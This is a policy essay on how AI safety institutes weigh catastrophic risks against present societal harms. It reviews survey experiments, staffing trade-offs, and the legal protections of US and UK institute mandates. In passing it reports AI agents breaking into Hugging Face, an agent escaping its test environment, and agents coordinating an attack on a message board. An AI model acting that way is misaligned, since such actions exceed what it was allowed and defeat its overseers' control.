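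Swoboda and colleagues found little support for any of these steps. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom. In 2024, California's governor signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. One member of the team worked at the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a six-month pause in AI development. The team also cited Biden's executive order as a sign that governments still dealt with bias, but Trump revoked it the month their paper appeared. Trump's officials dropped the bias work because they objected to it, so the change doesn't show that fear of extinction had crowded it out.

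Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the most direct test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines and their opening lines about either existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits, except for a control group, which read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are within ten years, or how great their impact would be if they occurred.

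| Change after reading about existential risk | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Asterisks mark results that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. The only result in the table that supports the distraction claim is from May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. That result just missed significance after the correction (adjusted p = 0.051), and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in June also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

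Five headlines are very little exposure compared with years of news. The participants could also give every harm a high rating, whereas a minister dividing a budget has to spend less on one program to spend more on another. The experiments took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, and headlines about a real loss of control might have a different effect.

Research on COVID-19 suggests another reason for caution. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found that as people in the US, Italy and China paid more attention to the virus and worried about it more, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) likewise found little decline in concern about climate change among 1,858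 British residents surveyed before and during the pandemic.

Hoes and Gilardi measured something closer to worry than to attention, so talk of extinction could still take up time in newspapers and parliaments without changing what people are concerned about. But *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that journalists around the world wrote most about societal risks, and that existential risks were a small part of the coverage.

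Whether work on one kind of risk distracts institutions from the other is harder to establish. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats the experiments as evidence against such distraction in individuals, but not as settling the question for institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

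### Do present harms crowd out catastrophe?

No published experiment seems to have tested the reverse claim directly. Hoes and Gilardi could have tested it, because one of their groups read only about immediate harms, but they report effects in their article only for the existential-risk headlines.

Other researchers have tested which messages make people want to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) tried several themes on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Social Change Lab got a similar result from a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58 and human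 extinction 14.

These results show that present harms are better at winning public support, but not that they weaken support for work on catastrophe. Talking about present harms may even strengthen that support. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence of messages won support for safeguards from all of the consultancy's focus groups, which included conservative and liberal men and women. The sequence began with problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in and ended with catastrophe. Focus groups are weak evidence, though, and a message that persuades people to support "guardrails" may not affect which guardrails they want.

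The forum post also reports a Seismic Foundation survey in which public concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. The fall is consistent with the reverse claim, but the figures don't show that everyday harms caused it.

### The case for putting catastrophic risk first

Bengio argues in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that even a small chance of catastrophe deserves serious attention because so much could be lost. Suppose the chance of extinction is 5%, the median answer when a survey asked machine-learning researchers about outcomes this bad from human-level AI. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 400 million lives. An institute that reduced the risk by a thousandth would save 400,000 lives in expectation, and few programs against everyday harms could match that.

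The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that human extinction would be worse than the number of deaths alone suggests. He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the 99% war was greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because survivors of the 99% war could rebuild civilization and humanity might then last for a very long time.

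*The Psychology of Existential Risk* found that laypeople did not judge extinction to be uniquely bad until given further prompts, whereas most people who had made preventing it their main cause judged it that way without any. Part of the disagreement over priorities is therefore about values, and better evidence on AI wouldn't settle that part.

Irreversibility is a separate reason. A government can compensate people whom a biased benefits system has wronged, then fix the system. Swoboda and colleagues point out that people would probably get only one chance to respond correctly if a superintelligent AI threatened humanity's existence. Prevention has to start before governments have the kind of evidence that usually justifies public spending. Bengio and colleagues (2024) add in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that AI safety research is lagging and that current governance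 barely addresses autonomous systems.

The argument's weak point is its estimate of how much an institute reduces the risk. If the reduction is one part in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the expected saving is less than one life, and nobody can measure which figure is closer to correct. The argument is stronger for weapons tests, because staff can at least check whether a developer fixed the weakness they found.

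### The case for putting present harms first

In *AI Causes Real Harm*, a 2023 essay in Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued for focusing on societal harms because they are more certain. They urged policymakers to rely on "solid scholarship" about the harms of AI, including the harm from handing authority to automated systems, and called machines going rogue and destroying humanity a "fantasy". Good evidence is useful in practice because researchers can, for example, count how many qualified people a screening tool rejects, change the tool and count again. Since the essay appeared, AI systems have acted against their developers' intentions outside the laboratory, so part of what Hanna and Bender dismissed has now been documented, though these incidents fall far short of destroying humanity.

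Others argue from justice. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a worry about "deferred justice", in which marginalized groups that AI already harms have to wait until someone has dealt with speculative future risks. On this view, a government owes its citizens equal treatment now and can't excuse a failure by pointing to a larger expected benefit for someone else, just as an employer couldn't excuse discrimination that way.

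Swoboda and colleagues summarize the philosopher David Thorstad's argument from accountability, which is that companies use talk of existential risk to appear responsible and so face less pressure to deal with harms they already cause. The law can pursue the maker and buyer of a discriminatory product, but people can easily lose sight of both in a story about a machine that turns on its creators. Compulsory tests for catastrophic risk would also hold companies to account, though, so the argument is a better objection to vague warnings than to regulation.

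The argument from certainty also has a gap, because knowing that a harm exists doesn't show that a testing institute is the right body to reduce it. Someone who lost a job offer because of biased software may get more help from a lawyer or an equality regulator than from another benchmark.

### Common causes and shared tools

In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024), Tokson, Arbel and Lin argue that regulators should deal with both present and future risks. One reason is that present harms can make a later catastrophe worse, which is the thesis of *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022). For example, an engineered virus would probably spread further if AI-made misinformation had made people distrust health officials.

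The categories also overlap in experts' judgments. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 risks and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. Losses of $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe, which is a fairly low threshold. Inequality and unemployment were among the five risks that stayed above 10% with practical countermeasures. When the experts chose the three areas that concerned them most, 27% included weapons and cyberattacks, and 22% included disinformation.

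An institute can also use many of the same tools for both kinds of work. One agreement with a developer can give several teams access to an unreleased model, and the same testing software can send it questions about nerve agents or job applicants. An incident-reporting system could take reports about a chatbot that encouraged self-harm and an agent that escaped from its test environment. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic literature review, found a great deal of safety research on current systems, including work on interpretability and on helping models resist deliberate attempts to mislead them.

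Some measures help with only one kind of risk. Developers can reduce bias by cleaning a model's training data, but Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that this may do nothing against existential risk. Teams may also compete for the short time a company gives them with a new model.

Staff may be the hardest resource to share. Roytburg and Miller analyzed 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one community. 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two communities. But they sorted papers by keywords, and about half of the researchers with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, so the division may be less rigid than it looks.

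If a virologist can't do a social scientist's job, work on security risks and work on societal harms compete mainly when an institute decides whom to hire. A growing institute, like the British one, can hire both, while the US center's flat budget makes that harder.

### How an institute might divide 100 staff

A simple example shows when dividing a fixed staff is worthwhile. Suppose that an institute has 100 staff, and that the value of *n* staff is 2√*n* on catastrophic risks and √*n* on societal harms. The square roots mean that each extra person adds less than the one before, since the first people hired do the most useful work. The 2 means that a team on catastrophic risks is worth twice as much as an equally large team on societal harms. If *n* people work on catastrophic risks and the rest on societal harms, the total value is

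*V* = 2√*n* + √(100 − *n*).

The best split is the point where one more person would add the same value to either team:

1/√*n* = 1/(2√(100 − *n*)), so *n* = 80.

With 80 people on catastrophic risks and 20 on societal harms, the total is 22.4. If all 100 work on catastrophic risks, it is 20. Specializing wastes some effort because the last 20 people add little to a team that already has 80.

In this example, the whole dispute about priorities is over the weight of 2 given to work on catastrophic risks. With equal weights, the best split would be 50 to 50. If work on catastrophic risks were worth ten times as much as work on societal harms, it would be 99 to 1. So someone who fully accepts the argument from scale might specialize almost completely, while someone who accepts it only partly would still keep a sizable team working on societal harms. The example ignores incentives like those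 in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, which could pull staff away from the split a director has chosen.

#### When each team needs a minimum size

New teams need people to build tests, arrange access and learn the subject before they produce anything useful. Suppose each line of work needs 20 staff before it yields any value. With *n* people on security risks and *m* on societal harms, the values are then 2√(*n* − 20) and √(*m* − 20). Running both teams uses up 40 of the 100 people, and the best split is 68 on security risks and 32 on societal harms, for a total value of 17.3. Putting all 100 on security risks uses up only 20 and gives 17.9.

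| Total staff | Best split, catastrophic to societal | Value of doing both | Value of specializing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28 to 22 | 7.1 | 11.0 |
| 100 | 68 to 32 | 17.3 | 17.9 |
| 120 | 84 to 36 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 200 | 148 to 52 | 28.3 | 26.8 |

With these values, doing both is better only if the institute has more than six times the minimum staff for one team. The US institute had around a dozen people in 2024–25, so doing both would have been better only if each team could start with fewer than two. For an institute with about 200 staff, roughly the size of the British one, doing both is better if the minimum is 33 or fewer. The real minimum is unknown, and it surely differs between a biology laboratory and a survey team, but a narrow remit is easier to defend at a very small institute than at a large one.

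Sharing tools can make covering both subjects better than specializing, even with 100 staff. If half of each team's start-up work serves both teams, that work takes 30 people instead of 40, and the value of doing both rises to 18.7. A director who wants to keep both subjects at a small institute should therefore look first for tests and access agreements that both teams can use.

#### Giving the other task to another body

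A government can also assign societal harms to another body. A new body would still need its own 20 people to get started. The option is more attractive if an existing body, such as an equality regulator, already has 20 people with the right skills and lacks only the staff to go further. The government could then leave 84 people at the institute and pay for 16 more at the regulator, for a total value of 20. If it gave the regulator the task but no extra staff, the total would stay at 17.9, because in this example the regulator's first 20 people produce nothing by themselves.

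If the regulator can't test unreleased models and this halves the value of its work, the best number of extra staff for it falls from 16 to about 5. The total is then 18.4, barely better than leaving societal harms out.

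## What makes an institute's mandate last when governments change?

No legal protection guarantees that an AI institute will keep its tasks after an election, but some protections would have slowed the changes of 2025 and 2026 or made ministers defend them to a legislature first. The British and American institutes had almost no such protection, so Peter Kyle could use a speech to drop bias from the British institute's remit, and Howard Lutnick could give the American institute a new task list in a press statement.

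The main bill before Congress would make the American center harder to abolish but not much harder to redirect. British ministers have not promised their institute any statutory powers.

### How often agencies die

Government agencies often end, though political scientists once thought they were nearly immortal. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of 175 American federal organizations that existed in 1923 were still operating in 1973. His comparison of two dates missed any agency that opened and closed in between. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis followed agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 62% had ended by the close of that period.

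Lewis estimated each agency's chance of ending in the next period if it was still operating. That chance rose when opponents of the agency's creators came to power. In a 2004 article, he found that agencies with some insulation from the president lasted longer. Part of that difference may come from popularity, since an agency with support in both parties is more likely to get legal protections and would probably have lasted without them.

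British agencies are vulnerable even without a change of party. In *The Politics of Agency Death* (2016), Oliver James and colleagues studied the UK's executive agencies between 1989 and 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had set up, and meeting performance targets did not make an agency safer.

These studies count closures, so both AI institutes would count as survivors. Research on programs is more relevant to what happened to them. In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell found that federal programs were more likely to end or shrink as the party balance in Congress moved further from what it was when the programs were created. A program on bias inside a surviving institute faces the same risk, and has less protection if no legislature voted for it.

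### A law without a budget

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on the effects of new technology. The office had three of the protections reformers now suggest for AI institutes: a founding law, a board split evenly between Democrats and Republicans, and a director with a six-year term. It published about 750 reports.

Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994 and wanted to cut spending, starting with Congress's own staff. The Office of Technology Assessment cost about $22 million a year. Critics complained that its studies took too long, and some Republicans still resented its skeptical work on missile defense in the 1980s. Congress gave it only enough money to shut down, and it closed in September 1995.

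Congress closed the office by cutting off its appropriation and never repealed the 1972 law. Supporters could therefore reopen the office without new legislation, but in three decades they have not secured the funding. In 2019 the House approved $6 million for a restart, but the Senate did not. That year Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, expanded its own technology assessments and so took on part of the office's former work.

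### What each protection would have changed

| Protection | Actual change | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Founding statute that names risks | Commerce left the authentication of AI-made content off the US center's task list in June 2025 | Lutnick would have had to keep the task on paper or ask Congress to remove it |
| Multi-year budget | The US center's funding stayed flat while its company agreements rose from two to five | Directors could have hired with more confidence, but only a larger sum would have covered the extra work |
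| Fixed-term director | Collin Burns and Chris Fall both left the US center within months in 2026 | It would have ruled out a temporary appointment like Fall's, but probably not saved Burns, who by the department's account was still going through onboarding |
| Duty to publish | The White House reportedly halted reports on leading models in June 2026 | Officials would have needed a legal exception for each report they withheld |
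| Board drawn from several parties | Kyle dropped bias from the British mandate in February 2025 | Opponents could have objected before the announcement |
| Separate bodies for separate risks | Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025 | None, because one order had given all the departments their tasks; separate laws would each have needed repeal |

In the National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021, Congress told NIST to write a voluntary risk framework and listed the qualities it should define, including fairness, bias and privacy. Trump could revoke Biden's executive order on AI in a day, but he told NIST to revise the framework, not to withdraw it. The statute protected the framework better than it protected NIST's work. In March 2025, while the law was in force, NIST removed fairness from its research agreements.

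Congress can cancel multi-year funding too. It used to fund the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years ahead so that politicians couldn't punish stations for current programs. In July 2025 it canceled about $1.1 billion it had already approved, and the corporation began to close. Still, opponents have to hold a vote to cancel advance funding, whereas they can end annual funding by not renewing it. The American center relies on annual funding, which for 2026 has a maximum but no guaranteed minimum. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the statement that accompanied the 2026 spending law, which gives the center "up to" $10 million but NIST's other AI research "no less than" $55 million.

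The British institute has come closest to a multi-year budget. The promise of steady funding in its founding paper had no legal force, but it let managers recruit specialists for work that takes years.

A fixed term helps only if the president can't dismiss the director early. Trump fired FBI director James Comey in 2017, less than four years into a ten-year term. American courts have since weakened protections against early dismissal. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings, including one on Trump's dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member, will significantly erode neutral technical oversight by independent agencies.

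A government can get around an institute's duty to publish by not requesting the work. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility must by law publish economic forecasts, but when Chancellor Kwasi Kwarteng announced large tax cuts in September 2022, he didn't ask it for one. Investors sold government bonds, partly because nobody had checked the figures, and in 2024 Parliament let the office act without being asked. An administration that wanted to avoid an embarrassing report on an American model could likewise cancel the test. The duty would have to cover which models the institute tests as well as what it publishes.

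A cross-party board can protect existing agreement between parties but can't create it. Such a board might have protected bias testing in Britain, where a Conservative government started the work and a Labour one ended it. In the US, it could easily have prevented bias testing, because Republican members would probably have opposed it from the beginning. The board might have settled on subjects both parties accept, such as weapons and child safety.

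### The bills in Congress

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has led the House effort to put the center into law. He sponsored a bill for the old AI Safety Institute in 2024 and said in February 2025 that he would "try again", as Baksh (2025) reported in *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST*.

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, which would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year for 2027 through 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much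 the center needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more but worried about the bill's later progress. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have lifted the draft's 15-person cap on hiring technical experts.

#### Which risks the bill names

The June 16 draft of the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) directs the center to measure risks "including national security risks and economic security risks". It names cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also lists seven security problems of AI systems themselves, such as jailbreaks, data leakage, tampering and model theft. It doesn't mention bias, misinformation or loss of control.

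The draft bill leaves room for work on risks it does not name. The director may assess "any relevant" AI system and take any other action needed for the center's purposes, and the word "including" means the list of named risks is not complete. A sympathetic director could use this wording to study loss of control, and the bill's support for interpretability research would help. But the next director could stop that work without breaking the law, so the bill protects contested work little better than Lutnick's task list does.

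The bill does more for the center's standing. The director would have a seat in any interagency White House process on AI policy and could send recommendations straight to the National Security Council. The center could also run classified evaluations, whereas Lutnick had given it the lead only on unclassified ones. Had the bill been law in June 2026, Trump would have found it harder to leave the center out of planning for the government's hacking tests.

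The clauses on publication would not have prevented that month's halt. The director "may" publish evaluations but would not have to. Information that companies provide would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the center could release it only with their consent. A company might argue that these restrictions cover any result from testing an unreleased model. If that argument succeeded, developers could block the publication of unfavorable results.

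The draft also does not give the director a fixed term. The Commerce Secretary appoints the director through the head of NIST, and the House Science Committee (2026) kept that arrangement in a substitute text of June 22. The law would expire five years after it took effect, so a future president could end the center by letting the law expire.

In the same session, the committee approved a separate bill on one societal topic, which would direct NIST to research how to detect and label AI-generated content, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. This is close to the work that Commerce dropped from the center's list in 2025. Republicans evidently supported it as consumer protection, to be done by another part of NIST.

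#### What has happened since

AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a page in the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, lists no action on the bill after the committee's vote. A Senate bill, S. 3952, would also create the center in law and require outside audits, according to the unofficial summary in Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

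Obernolte was also working on a larger plan with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, released in early June, would have given the center $100 million a year for three years, FedScoop reported. Their next version, the FRONTIER Act of July 23, gives the main role to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill never mentions the center and that the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation. Obernolte has thus sponsored two bills that would strengthen different offices in the same department.

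In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported no consensus on AI legislation and a president still opposed to regulation. In October, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to give the center enough money and expertise, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

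The bills will lapse with the current Congress unless both chambers pass them by early January 2027, and sponsors will then have to start again. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, as Klaassen, Klonick and Smith note in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). They could write societal harms into a new version, but Trump could veto it, and including bias among those harms might lose the Republican votes that made the committee vote unanimous.

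### Britain's institute without a law

Labour once planned to go further than Congress. In November 2024 Kyle said the AI bill would make companies' testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, with its own management outside a department. Ministers later postponed the bill.

In July 2025 an MP asked whether Kyle would give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a junior minister in his department, replied but didn't answer directly. She wrote that existing expert regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use". That is a reasonable argument against making the institute police hospital software or hiring tools, but not against giving it a right to test a frontier model before release, when there is no point of use yet and no other regulator has the expertise.

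Backbenchers have offered their own bills. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced one in March 2025 to create an AI Authority that would look for gaps between regulators. In September 2026 Labour's Alex Sobel presented a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. The government refused to support the ban but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). By the end of November Britain still had no law to compel companies.

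If ministers legislate only on national security, the institute might gain a legal right to test for weapons risks while its studies of emotional dependence still rely on goodwill. That would make the societal work easier to drop than it is now.

Putting an institute's mandate in statute would slow a British government that wanted to change it, though a government with a majority could still repeal the statute. In August 2010, ministers announced that they would abolish the Audit Commission, a statutory body that checked local government spending. They needed an act of Parliament to do it, and the commission did not close until March 2015. By contrast, Kyle's decision on bias took effect as soon as he announced it.

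### Evaluators outside government

Another approach is to put some testing where no minister can redirect it. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, assign them to developers and collect fees from companies that opt in. Companies now either test their own models or choose the outside firm that tests them.

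Who chooses the auditor seems to matter a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the assignment alone may not explain the results. The findings may also apply less well to AI, because smoke is much easier to measure than a model's tendency to deceive.

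Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would instead have required large developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", give it access to company materials and let it report to the center, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Developers could have chosen their auditor. The FRONTIER Act also includes independent audits, along with incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

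In September, twenty organizations asked the Senate for mandatory, independent audits. The signatories of the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), range from Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The letter focuses on catastrophic risks and mentions protections for children using chatbots as a matter for other legislation.

Private auditors can't fully replace an institute. They would lack classified knowledge about weapons and would test for whatever the accreditation rules required. An administration that disliked bias tests could leave them out of those rules, just as Commerce left them off the center's list. Evaluators funded by a foundation or a university would be harder for politicians to control, but they would depend on companies for access to unreleased models.

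### What protection costs

A detailed mandate can become outdated. Few people writing a law in 2023 would have included a thousand agents coordinating an attack on a message board, and some of the seven security problems in Obernolte's bill may be outdated within a few years. Legislators can reduce this problem by naming kinds of harm and letting staff choose the tests. They could also let ministers change the list, as long as the ministers first notify the legislature and give reasons. Under that rule, Kyle would probably still have got his way, given Labour's majority, but he would have had to say who would do the bias tests instead.

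Independence can also reduce an institute's influence. The British institute's directors could get a letter warning about loss of control to the prime minister because they work in the Cabinet Office and he trusts them. An arm's-length body might have found it easier to publish such a letter but harder to get it read. In *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a much larger center with secure computing facilities that would stay inside the Commerce Department.

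Companies are the harder problem because, while access is voluntary, a duty to publish gives a developer a reason to withhold its next model. The duty works best alongside a legal right to test models, which would remove that threat, but neither government has been willing to introduce one. Without that right, the duty could still safely cover models that anyone can already use.

Separate bodies keep one minister's decision from ending all of the work, but some risks will not clearly belong to any one of them. Andy Burnham's reorganization, for example, put the AI Security Institute, misinformation and equality policy under three different departments. If a popular chatbot began to discourage voters of one ethnic group from voting, all three departments could claim the case, and each could reasonably expect another to take it. A government that divides the work this way needs to make someone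 responsible for catching such cases, a role Holmes's AI Authority would have had. It also needs to give the other bodies access to the institute's tests.
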